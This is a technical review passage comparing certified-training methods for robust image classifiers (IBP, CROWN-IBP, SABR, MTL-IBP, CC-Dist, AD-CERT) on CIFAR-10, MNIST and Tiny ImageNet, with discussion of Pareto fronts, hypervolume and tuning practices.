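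Six methods in five settings give 30 comparisons between CTBench and the published results. Certified accuracy rose in 26 of them, which supports the claim that almost all methods improved. The four exceptions are:

- CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from 33.38% to 32.59%
- TAPS on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, from 61.56% to 61.27%
- MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from 35.44% to 35.41%
- MTL-IBP on MNIST at 0.1, from 98.38% to 98.37%

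The last two are negligible, and even the drop for TAPS is small, given that it is measured against what was probably the best of three runs.

The improvement is much less general if clean accuracy counts too. Clean accuracy rose in only 16 of the 30 comparisons. CTBench's network dominates the published one in 14 cases, meaning that it is better on both measures. The published network dominates in two cases, and in the other 14 neither does. Most of the clear improvements are on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only IBP improved on both measures:

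| Method | Clean, published (%) | Clean, CTBench (%) | Certified, published (%) | Certified, CTBench (%) | Change in sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 | 67.49 | 52.85 | 55.99 | +3.79 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 | 67.60 | 53.97 | 57.11 | −0.78 |
| SABR | 79.24 | 77.86 | 62.84 | 63.61 | −0.61 |
| TAPS | 75.09 | 74.44 | 61.56 | 61.27 | −0.94 |
| STAPS | 79.76 | 77.05 | 62.98 | 64.21 | −1.48 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 | 78.82 | 63.24 | 64.41 | −0.12 |

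The last column is the sum of clean and certified accuracy, which De Palma and colleagues used to compare trade-offs. By that measure, five of the six methods got worse. CROWN-IBP, for example, gained 3.14 points of certified accuracy but lost 3.92 points of clean accuracy.

With retuning, MTL-IBP gained 1.17 points of certified accuracy and lost 1.29 points of clean accuracy, so neither the original nor the retuned result is better on both metrics. Repeated runs suggest that the two results reflect different trade-offs rather than chance variation between seeds. De Palma trained MTL-IBP four times with an α of 0.004 and obtained averages of 79.87% clean and 63.21% certified accuracy, very close to the original figures. Mao and colleagues' three runs, with an α of 0.01, average 78.91% and 64.00%.

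Mao and colleagues did not always compare against the best published results on Tiny ImageNet. They report that SABR improved on its original figures, reaching 30.58% clean and 20.96% certified accuracy. But De Palma and colleagues had already retuned SABR with a much lower λ and achieved almost five points more certified accuracy than CTBench, which kept λ at 0.4. SABR comes fifth of six in CTBench's ranking for this dataset, behind CROWN-IBP. De Palma and colleagues' result would put it second, behind MTL-IBP. A shared codebase and a tuning search do not guarantee a fair ranking if the search leaves out the values that suit a method.

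### Certified accuracy as the main measure

Mao and colleagues recommend certified accuracy as the main measure for certified training, with clean accuracy as a bonus and adversarial accuracy for reference. They chose this order because clean and certified accuracy often conflict, and because earlier work also aimed to maximise certified accuracy. Keeping the same goal lets readers compare CTBench with the older results.

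There is a good argument for tuning every method for one goal, whatever it is. When that goal is certified accuracy, the certified results show how many proofs each method can achieve. Earlier tables did not show this because they mixed tuning rules. The drawback is that the clean accuracies are by-products of the search. They describe the networks that Mao and colleagues selected, and each method might reach a higher clean accuracy with almost as many proofs.

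Kaulen and colleagues raise this objection, arguing that tuning for one trade-off, which often favoured certified accuracy, led to "markedly reduced clean accuracy" on some benchmarks. Their clearest example is MTL-IBP at 2/255, where CTBench's higher certified accuracy came with lower clean accuracy. That loss was not necessary, because the MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy in their own search is better than CTBench's on both measures. Its clean accuracy is about one percentage point higher, though the gain in certified accuracy is too small to matter.

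The same objection applies to the large clean-accuracy gap at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues confirm that the methods reach about the same certified accuracy at this radius, but their clean accuracies differ much less than in CTBench. Part of MTL-IBP's 5.77-point lead over IBP therefore probably comes from tuning IBP without regard to clean accuracy.

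## The 2026 Pareto-front study: comparing whole trade-off curves

CTBench reports one network per method in each setting, so readers cannot tell what the same method would achieve with more weight on clean accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (ICML 2026), Kaulen and colleagues searched for a series of networks for each method, from high clean accuracy to high certified accuracy, and compared the series. They conclude that IBP and CROWN-IBP perform much better than published results suggested, and that SABR and MTL-IBP are each best in a different part of the trade-off. The evidence for the first conclusion is strong. The second holds clearly on Tiny ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy is 12 images out of 10,000.

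### Dominance, Pareto fronts and hypervolume

Let c be a network's clean accuracy and v its certified accuracy. Network A dominates network B if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one:

c(A) ≥ c(B) and v(A) ≥ v(B), and either c(A) > c(B) or v(A) > v(B)

The Pareto front of a set of networks consists of those that no other network in the set dominates. Along the front, any gain in clean accuracy lowers certified accuracy. Comparing networks by dominance doesn't require weighting one accuracy against the other, so it avoids the arbitrary weights in the usual tuning rules. But it leaves many pairs unranked, including 14 of the 30 compared between CTBench and the published results.

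Hypervolume reduces a front to one number. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define it as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With two measures, this region is an area. If the reference point is 0% on both, a single network covers a rectangle with sides c and v, so its hypervolume is c × v. Several networks cover overlapping rectangles, and the overlap counts only once. For a front of n networks, sorted from the highest clean accuracy to the lowest:

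hypervolume = c₁v₁ + c₂(v₂ − v₁) + … + cₙ(vₙ − vₙ₋₁)

If one front dominates another, it also has the larger hypervolume. *R2 v2* (2024), a paper on measures for comparing fronts, reports that only hypervolume and measures based on it are known to have this guarantee. A larger hypervolume does not imply dominance, because when two fronts cross, one usually has the larger hypervolume even though neither dominates.

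### The search

For each method and setting, Kaulen and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Choose a range for every training setting that might matter. MTL-IBP and SABR have 14 each, including the learning rate, the L1 penalty, the strength of the attack, the radius used in training and the trade-off parameter.
2. Train 10 networks with random settings. Measure clean accuracy on the test images, and certified accuracy with fast incomplete verifiers.
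3. Fit a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to each of the two measures. It predicts the result of any untried combination of settings and how uncertain that prediction is.
4. Train a network with the most promising combination, add its result to the data and refit the models. Repeat until there are 100 networks.
5. Run the whole search three times with different random seeds and merge the three fronts.
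6. If the merged front has more than five networks, group those that lie within 0.05 percentage points of each other and keep one at random from each group.
7. Run the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on the remaining networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, and build the final front from these certified accuracies.

In step 4, the most promising combination is the one with the largest expected gain in the current front's hypervolume, calculated from the models' predictions. This rule comes from *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020). Suppose the front so far is one network with 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy. A network with 82% and 59% would add (0.82 − 0.80) × 0.59 ≈ 0.012, while one with 79% and 59% would add nothing, because the existing network dominates it.

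Without minimum accuracies, the search might spend much of its time near adversarial training, where clean accuracy is high but few predictions can be certified. Kaulen and colleagues therefore set minimums for clean and certified accuracy, and a network below either one adds no hypervolume. The minimums are 60% clean and 40% certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 40% and 25% at 8/255, and 20% and 15% on Tiny ImageNet.

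Step 2 uses fast verifiers because complete verification of all 300 networks per method would take far too long. For each image, the search tries IBP first, then CROWN-IBP if IBP fails, and then CROWN, which uses linear bounds throughout the network.

### Which methods reach the front

Kaulen and colleagues list three networks from each final front: the one with the highest clean accuracy, one from the middle, and the one with the highest certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's front on Tiny ImageNet has only two networks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

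| Setting | Method | Highest clean | Middle | Highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 77.69 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 56.87 / 32.83 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
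| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 58.12 / 31.55 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 55.03 / 34.72 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 31.21 / 20.96 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 42.10 / 27.42 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | – | 39.75 / 30.67 |

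They then merged the fronts of all methods into one combined front per setting. At 2/255, it contains only SABR and MTL-IBP networks. SABR leads where clean accuracy is high. Its middle network dominates MTL-IBP's most accurate one, with 0.42 points more clean accuracy and 1.29 points more certified accuracy. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, 64.61% against SABR's 64.49%, but Kaulen and colleagues treat differences within half a point as insignificant, so the two methods are effectively tied there.

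On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP and SABR again share the front, and choosing between them means trading clean accuracy against certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's best-certified network has 3.25 points more certified accuracy than SABR's middle network but 2.35 points less clean accuracy.

At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, including IBP, the oldest. IBP and CROWN-IBP reach the highest clean accuracies, while MTL-IBP and SABR do better where certified accuracy is high. IBP's most accurate network has 3.38 points more clean accuracy than MTL-IBP's, but 4.22 points less certified accuracy. IBP's lead in clean accuracy also applies only above the search's minimum of 25% certified accuracy, because SABR and MTL-IBP can give up nearly all their certified accuracy for more clean accuracy.

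Kaulen and colleagues also ran the search on MNIST at 0.3, with a shorter limit of 300 seconds per image. IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all reached the combined front with very similar results. One IBP network has 94.00% certified accuracy, slightly more than any method in CTBench. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that the field has reached a performance barrier on this benchmark, which fits CTBench's finding that IBP nearly matches the newer methods there.

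### Gains over the published networks

To compare the fronts with earlier work, Kaulen and colleagues paired each published network with one of their own. These are eight of the pairs, again with clean accuracy first:

| Setting | Method | Source of published network | Published (%) | New (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | CTBench | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | original paper | 79.24 / 62.84 | 81.96 / 64.11 |
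| | MTL-IBP | original paper | 80.11 / 63.24 | 79.95 / 63.99 |
| | IBP | CTBench | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | CTBench | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| | IBP | CTBench | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | original paper | 28.85 / 20.46 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | CTBench | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

CROWN-IBP improved most at 2/255, by 8.73 points of clean accuracy and 3.83 points of certified accuracy. Another network on its front has the same certified accuracy as CTBench's, 57.11%, and ten points more clean accuracy. Tuning may not explain all of this improvement, because Kaulen and colleagues ran CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 without loss fusion, a shortcut for calculating its loss with less computation. They left it out because the results were generally better without it.

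SABR's gain on Tiny ImageNet is even larger when measured from its original network, at 11.76 points of clean and 8.40 points of certified accuracy, but that network is a weak baseline. The gain over De Palma and colleagues' retuned SABR network is 1.93 points of clean and 3.01 points of certified accuracy.

The new network dominates the published one in 19 of the 24 pairs across the three settings. Four of the five exceptions are SABR and MTL-IBP networks at 8/255. At that radius, CTBench's MTL-IBP network dominates the new one, but only by 0.10 points of clean accuracy and 0.14 points of certified accuracy. The search thus improved the older methods in every setting and the newer ones mainly at small radii.

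At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in clean accuracy is smaller in the 2026 study than in CTBench. CTBench reported a lead of 5.77 points at nearly the same certified accuracy. In the 2026 study, a similar pair of networks differs by 3.20 points (54.18% against 50.98%), with certified accuracies of 35.27% for MTL-IBP and 35.35% for IBP. Nearly all of the change comes from a better IBP network. Another IBP network reaches 52.59% clean accuracy, which reduces the lead to 1.59 points, though its certified accuracy of 35.09% is 0.18 points below MTL-IBP's. MTL-IBP still has an advantage, but much of the lead in CTBench came from how CTBench tuned IBP.

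### Settings behind the gains

IBP improved because Kaulen and colleagues brought back the clean loss, which much of the field had dropped from IBP training. The original IBP method mixed the clean loss with the IBP loss, much as CTBench's formula does, using a weight κ on the clean loss that starts high and falls during training. Later work often set κ to 0 throughout, which leaves only the IBP loss. In the new search, κ could end anywhere between 0 and 1, and it acts as a trade-off parameter for IBP. For the three IBP networks at 2/255 in the table of fronts, the listed settings give a final κ of about 0.89, 0.51 and 0.18, in order of falling clean accuracy, so the most accurate "plain IBP" network ends training with most of the loss weight on the clean loss.

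SABR and MTL-IBP improved through combinations of settings that tuning λ or α alone would not have found. SABR's middle network at 2/255 has a λ of 0.012, about an eighth of the published value, which makes the box very small, but it trains at 1.55 times the test radius and lets the attack search 2.85 times as far. The MTL-IBP networks are similar, with an α of 0.001 to 0.002 instead of 0.004, a slightly larger training radius and an attack radius about twice the usual size.

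Different software could also have produced the gains, as it did in some of CTBench's comparisons. Kaulen and colleagues checked this by retraining published configurations in their own code and certifying the networks with CROWN. At 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 80.04% clean and 50.09% certified accuracy, close to the published fast-verifier results of 80.11% and 51.35%. At 8/255, its certified accuracy was 2.31 points below the published figure. Their code therefore gave MTL-IBP no advantage.

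### Two fronts, one number each

The three listed networks per method are enough to work out the hypervolumes at 2/255 by hand, with 0% on both measures as the reference point:

SABR: 0.8310 × 0.6003 + 0.8196 × (0.6411 − 0.6003) + 0.7990 × (0.6449 − 0.6411) ≈ 0.499 + 0.033 + 0.003 = 0.535

MTL-IBP: 0.8154 × 0.6282 + 0.7987 × (0.6454 − 0.6282) + 0.7910 × (0.6461 − 0.6454) ≈ 0.512 + 0.014 + 0.001 = 0.527

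Both fronts also contain unlisted networks. The listed ones include the two ends of each front, so any unlisted network must lie between two of them on both measures. Together, the unlisted networks could add at most 0.0005 to SABR's hypervolume and 0.0003 to MTL-IBP's, so SABR still has the larger hypervolume under complete verification.

Kaulen and colleagues' hypervolume table has the two methods in the opposite order, with 0.4823 for MTL-IBP and 0.4752 for SABR, measured from the same reference point. Both values are lower than the hypervolume three of the final networks give on their own, and adding networks to a front cannot reduce its hypervolume, so the table almost certainly uses certified accuracies from the fast verifiers. It also tracks the fronts after 10, 20, 50, 75 and 100 trials per seed, and most networks from those trials never went through complete verification. Switching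 to the complete verifier adds about 0.060 to SABR's hypervolume and 0.044 to MTL-IBP's, which reverses their order.

Even with the verifier fixed, the ranking depends on the reference point. Someone with no use for a certified accuracy below 60% could set the reference point at 0% clean and 60% certified accuracy. The listed networks then give MTL-IBP a hypervolume of 0.0373 and SABR 0.0367, so MTL-IBP comes first. *Dominance Move* (2017) contains a similar example with two made-up sets of solutions, whose hypervolumes are 44 and 40 from one reference point and 48 and 49 from another.

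A reference point far from the front also favours methods with extreme results, as *R2 v2* explains. At 8/255, this helps IBP, whose front extends to 62.20% clean accuracy. With the reference point at 0% clean and 0% certified accuracy, IBP's three listed networks have the largest hypervolume, at 0.215, compared with 0.209 for CROWN-IBP and MTL-IBP and 0.205 for SABR. A user who needs at least 34% certified accuracy cannot use the high-clean-accuracy end of IBP's front and would do better with MTL-IBP, whose best-certified network dominates IBP's.

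Kaulen and colleagues use hypervolume to guide the search and track its progress, but they compare the methods by looking at the fronts themselves. A single hypervolume value does not show where on the front a method is strong.

### Tuning on the test images

In their main experiments, Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on the test images, as earlier researchers had done. They call this practice "clearly problematic" and measured its effect on CIFAR-10. They set aside 20% of the training images as a validation set, repeated the search using accuracy on those images, and evaluated the resulting networks on the test set. The test-tuned front dominated the validation-tuned one for every method at 2/255 and most of the time at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks perform on new images.

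Some of the difference may instead come from training on fewer images. The validation set took 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, and unless the networks were retrained on all 50,000 afterwards, the smaller training set alone could have lowered the fronts.

Tuning on test images affects the ranking of methods less than it affects their accuracies. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that rankings rarely change when all models are tuned on the same data, but that comparing a test-tuned model with a validation-tuned one favours the test-tuned model. If this result, which comes from experiments on machine learning in general, also holds for certified training, the comparison between SABR and MTL-IBP is more reliable than the individual accuracies. However, new methods tuned on validation data would look worse than they are when compared with these fronts.

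### One training run per network

Each combination of settings got only one training run during the search. Results vary from run to run, so some settings reach the front by luck while better ones miss it. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes the general problem, in which an aggressive search over noisy scores can pick settings that do worse on unseen data. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen settings at 2/255 with three seeds, some of the averages dominated others, so they no longer formed a front.

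To allow for this, they count a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw over three seeds. This threshold is lenient because, if single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so chance alone would often produce a larger difference than the threshold. CROWN-IBP's gains at 2/255 are many times larger than the threshold. SABR's 1.27-point gain in certified accuracy over its original network is less certain, though its clean accuracy also rose by 2.72 points.

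### How well the fast verifiers guide the search

The search can only find good networks if the fast verifiers rank them in roughly the same order as complete verification. Kaulen and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the networks on which they ran complete verification, the correlation averages 0.76 across methods and settings. At 8/255 the values range from 0.84 to 1.00. They are lower at the smaller radii, with 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and 0.39 for SABR on Tiny ImageNet. MTL-IBP's perfect correlation on Tiny ImageNet is weak evidence because it is based on only two networks.

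A low correlation is partly expected, since networks on one front can have very similar certified accuracies, and small differences can change their order. The larger risk is missing good networks outside this sample, because a network that the fast verifiers rate poorly never reaches the complete verifier, even if that verifier would have certified many more inputs. This could most affect the methods that depend most on branch and bound, which at 2/255 are SABR and MTL-IBP. Their fronts at 2/255 may therefore be too low, but checking this would require many more complete verification runs.

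The ranges in step 1 also restrict the fronts. Kaulen and colleagues capped λ and α at 0.5. At 8/255, SABR's best-certified network is at that limit and has a certified accuracy of 34.96%, while the original SABR paper and CTBench reported higher values of 35.13% and 35.34%. A higher limit might have recovered those networks. On Tiny ImageNet, both MTL-IBP networks and two of the three listed SABR networks are at the lower limit of 0.001, so smaller values might extend those fronts towards higher clean accuracy.

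### Varying α alone

Kaulen and colleagues also drew a curve for MTL-IBP in a much simpler way. They took good published settings and changed only the trade-off parameter α, trying 20 values. Their full search found some better networks than this at 2/255, but at 8/255 it was only competitive with the simple curve.

The simple curve needs 20 training runs instead of 300, so at 8/255 it is the better choice for anyone who already has good settings. Kaulen and colleagues object that finding such settings takes expertise and a lot of computing time beyond the 20 runs. This objection is strongest for new methods and datasets. The advantage of the full search at 2/255 is uncertain, because they compared the two curves using only CROWN, in the setting where its ranking of MTL-IBP networks agreed least with complete verification.

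### Methods and measures outside the comparison

The study leaves out TAPS and STAPS, although STAPS had the second-highest certified accuracy in CTBench at 2/255. The combined fronts therefore show the best of only four methods, and including STAPS might have added points to them. Kaulen and colleagues also ran the search for CC-IBP and Exp-IBP, the other two expressive losses, but certified those networks only with fast verifiers. CC-IBP did better than MTL-IBP at 2/255 when clean accuracy was high, but MTL-IBP dominated both CC-IBP and Exp-IBP at 8/255.

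The main experiments also use a single network design, CNN7. In a preliminary test at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues tried four other designs with a limit of 300 seconds per image. A wider CNN7 did very well across the whole trade-off, but standard CNN7 networks still made up more than half of SABR's combined front. The shorter limit may have favoured the smaller networks, which are easier to verify.

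The fronts compare networks only on clean and certified accuracy. Adding a third measure can put a dominated network on the front, because a network isn't dominated by another that it beats on at least one measure. At 2/255, for example, every IBP network in the table of fronts is dominated, but IBP would probably be on the front if training time counted too, since its search took less than half as long as SABR's or MTL-IBP's. Adding accuracy under attack could also change the front.

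### The recommendation and the CTRAIN library

Kaulen and colleagues recommend comparing certified training methods by their Pareto fronts, after a standard search over all settings, so that users can choose a method according to how much clean accuracy they need. They also want researchers to concentrate on larger radii, where progress has stalled, and on networks that take little computation to verify. If computing time is limited, they advise shortening the verifier's time limit before reducing the number of trials, because a limit of 100 seconds gave nearly the same fronts on CIFAR-10.

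The main obstacle is that a new method needs 300 training runs per setting, and Kaulen and colleagues accept that this could restrict the field to groups with large computing resources. Later researchers can reuse the existing fronts instead of repeating the search for older methods. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) released 145 trained networks from the final fronts, along with their accuracies, as *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*.

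The search is part of *CTRAIN*, a free software library from RWTH Aachen University that reached version 1.0.0 in October 2026. The library implements nine training methods, including TAPS and STAPS, and can evaluate networks with PGD attacks, fast verifiers and α,β-CROWN. One command runs the search and returns every network on the front. The user sets the number of trials and the minimum accuracies.

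CTRAIN lets the user choose the tuning data, and its examples differ. The example on the library's main page sets aside part of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation, while a short MNIST tutorial uses the test images for the search. The CIFAR-10 example computes a whole front and then selects the network with the highest certified accuracy.

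## Two 2026 distillation methods: how a gain depends on the comparison

CC-Dist and AD-CERT, two certified training methods from 2026, each add a second network to an existing method to guide training. De Palma, who proposed CC-Dist in February, reports gains in both clean and certified accuracy. In June, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma proposed AD-CERT in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), reporting up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than CC-Dist. The size of both gains depends heavily on the comparison. Most of the 5.40 points disappear when AD-CERT is compared with CC-Dist's original results instead of the rerun by Melis and colleagues, and some older methods do about as well as the new ones when their settings are thoroughly tuned.

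### Learning from a robust teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In both new methods, the two networks normally have the same CNN7 design, and the teacher is trained adversarially with PGD. The goal is a student that gains some of the teacher's higher accuracy while an IBP loss keeps it easy to verify.

CC-Dist matches the teacher's features, which are the values that the last layer turns into class scores. It builds on CC-IBP, the expressive loss that averages margins from an attack and from IBP:

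CC-Dist loss = CC-IBP loss + β × feature distance

For each feature, the distance comes from three steps:

1. Compute the student's value on the attack's image, and IBP's lower and upper bounds over the whole radius.
2. Move from the attack's value towards each bound by a fraction α, the same α as in the CC-IBP loss. This gives an interval.
3. Find the end of the interval that lies further from the teacher's value on the unmodified image, and square the difference.

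Suppose a feature has the value 2 on the attack's image, its IBP bounds are 0 and 10, and α is 0.01. The interval then runs from 1.98 to 2.08. If the teacher's value is 1.5, the end further from it is 2.08, so the feature adds (2.08 − 1.5)² ≈ 0.34 to the distance.

The teacher has to be robust for this to work. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, when De Palma used a teacher from standard training, the student's clean accuracy barely changed, but its certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below what CC-IBP reaches without a teacher.

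AD-CERT matches the teacher's output probabilities instead. It is MTL-IBP with a different adversarial part:

AD-CERT loss = (1 − α) × divergence + α × loss computed from IBP's limits

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the student's probabilities on the adversarial image are from the teacher's on the unmodified image. Melis and colleagues prove that minimising it amounts to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. The ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling as the student's margin grows, whereas the divergence is smallest at a finite margin. If the teacher gives the correct class 80% and another class 10%, the target margin between them is ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.08. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite target makes the loss smoother.

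### CC-Dist against CC-IBP

De Palma trained CC-Dist and CC-IBP six times each in four settings. The baseline, CC-IBP, is the same code with β set to 0, so both methods share the software, verifier and time limit. The table gives means with 95% confidence intervals. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Setting | Method | Clean (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
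| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59 ± 0.15 | 70.62 ± 0.17 | 64.43 ± 0.24 |
| | CC-IBP | 79.83 ± 0.29 | 69.03 ± 0.31 | 63.51 ± 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18 ± 0.25 | 36.40 ± 0.35 | 35.05 ± 0.50 |
| | CC-IBP | 54.13 ± 0.32 | 36.06 ± 0.42 | 34.89 ± 0.39 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86 ± 0.21 | 32.30 ± 0.07 | 27.61 ± 0.21 |
| | CC-IBP | 41.31 ± 0.40 | 30.00 ± 0.25 | 26.45 ± 0.24 |
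| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62 ± 0.94 | 18.35 ± 0.69 | 14.12 ± 0.19 |
| | CC-IBP | 26.41 ± 0.95 | 16.75 ± 0.52 | 13.56 ± 0.15 |

De Palma counts a gain as significant if the two intervals do not overlap. By that standard, CC-Dist improves all three measures in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where only the gain in clean accuracy is significant. A table of certified accuracy alone would show no significant gain there (35.05% against 34.89%), although the distilled networks correctly classify about 105 more of the 10,000 unmodified test images. De Palma estimates that they also take about 75% longer to verify at this radius.

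Distillation also helps methods other than CC-IBP, at least at small radii. De Palma added a teacher to SABR and MTL-IBP and trained each version four times. At 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose significantly for both methods, and certified accuracy rose significantly for MTL-IBP. At 8/255 nothing changed significantly for either method, so the gain in clean accuracy at that radius may be specific to CC-IBP.

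The comparison with CC-IBP is uneven in one respect, because De Palma trained several teachers and kept the one whose student did best on the test images, while CC-IBP involves no such choice. On CIFAR-10 the other main settings were the same for both methods, and six repetitions limit how much a lucky choice could add to the measured gain.

De Palma followed common practice and compared a single run of CC-Dist, the first of six, with published results. That run reached 64.60% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 27.88% on Tiny ImageNet, ahead of CTBench's MTL-IBP networks by 0.19 and 0.15 points. With the six-run means, CC-Dist leads by 0.02 points, or two images, at 2/255 and trails by 0.12 points on Tiny ImageNet. Its leads in clean accuracy, 2.77 and 7.89 points, are far too large to depend on which run is reported.

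### The 5.40-point gain of AD-CERT

Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in CTBench's code, with the same teacher, settings and verifier as AD-CERT. The table also includes De Palma's own mean results for CC-Dist.

| Setting | Network | Clean (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.38 | 65.20 |
| | CC-Dist, rerun | 81.04 | 69.97 | 59.80 |
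| | CC-Dist, original | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49 | 36.46 | 35.60 |
| | CC-Dist, rerun | 54.32 | 35.69 | 34.55 |
| | CC-Dist, original | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38 | 30.68 | 27.68 |
| | CC-Dist, rerun | 43.79 | 32.66 | 23.57 |
| | CC-Dist, original | 43.86 | 32.30 | 27.61 |

The 5.40-point gain at 2/255 is the difference between certified accuracies of 65.20% and 59.80%. In the same comparison, AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 1.83 points lower, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.59 points lower. Only the certified gain appears in the abstract.

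Most of that gain comes from the low result for CC-Dist in the rerun. Against De Palma's mean, AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy is only 0.77 points at 2/255, and on Tiny ImageNet it shrinks from 4.11 points to 0.07. The rerun reproduced De Palma's clean accuracy fairly well, so the main change was that the rerun networks were harder to verify. At 2/255, the rerun network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 59.80% to 69.97%, while AD-CERT's lies between 65.20% and 68.38%. More of AD-CERT's predictions can be proved robust, but because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from them which network is more robust.

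It is not clear why the rerun did so much worse. It used AD-CERT's settings, although the IBP weight and L1 penalty match De Palma's. Melis and colleagues name the teacher as the main remaining difference and accept that more tuning of CC-Dist could narrow the gap. They tested four teachers, but only at 8/255, where CC-Dist's certified accuracy ranged from 33.75% to 34.81%. If the teacher matters about as much at 2/255, it cannot explain a drop of 4.63 points. The two codebases also handle batch normalisation differently, and how it is handled had large effects in some of CTBench's tests.

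The best evidence for AD-CERT comes from 8/255. Over three seeds in the same code, AD-CERT averaged 53.76% clean and 35.78% certified accuracy, while CC-Dist averaged 53.73% and 34.68%. AD-CERT also had higher certified accuracy with each of the four teachers. De Palma's own CC-Dist networks are again stronger than the rerun. They have 1.42 points more clean accuracy than AD-CERT but 0.73 points less certified accuracy, so neither method is better on both metrics.

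Melis and colleagues conclude that matching probabilities works better for certification than matching features. De Palma had found the opposite at 2/255. There, CC-Dist reached 81.55% clean and 64.60% certified accuracy when it matched features, and 80.61% and 63.65% when it matched outputs. Both results can be right because the two methods match outputs differently. De Palma kept the whole CC-IBP loss and compared the teacher's outputs with margins that included IBP bounds. AD-CERT excludes the bounds from the comparison and drops the ordinary adversarial loss. Each experiment also used settings chosen for the method that performed better.

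MTL-IBP is the closest baseline for AD-CERT, since only the adversarial part of the loss differs. At 2/255, AD-CERT's main result is 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy, compared with 78.82% and 64.41% for CTBench's MTL-IBP network. (The 65.20% in the comparison with CC-Dist seems to come from a second verification of the same AD-CERT network.) At 8/255, Melis and colleagues' own three runs of MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% certified accuracy, with a reported spread of 0.90 points. AD-CERT's result is 0.73 points higher, a gap smaller than that spread.

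### Comparison with retuned older methods

Neither paper compares its method with the networks that Kaulen and colleagues found by tuning all the main settings of each older method at once. The next table makes this comparison, using one network from each retuned front. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. The CC-Dist figures are means over six runs.

| Setting | CC-Dist | AD-CERT | SABR, retuned | MTL-IBP, retuned |
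|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At 2/255, retuned SABR has 0.37 points more clean accuracy than CC-Dist and 0.32 points less certified accuracy. Both differences are below the half-point threshold that Kaulen and colleagues use for significance. AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the four, but only 0.54 points more than MTL-IBP, which has 0.66 points more clean accuracy than AD-CERT.

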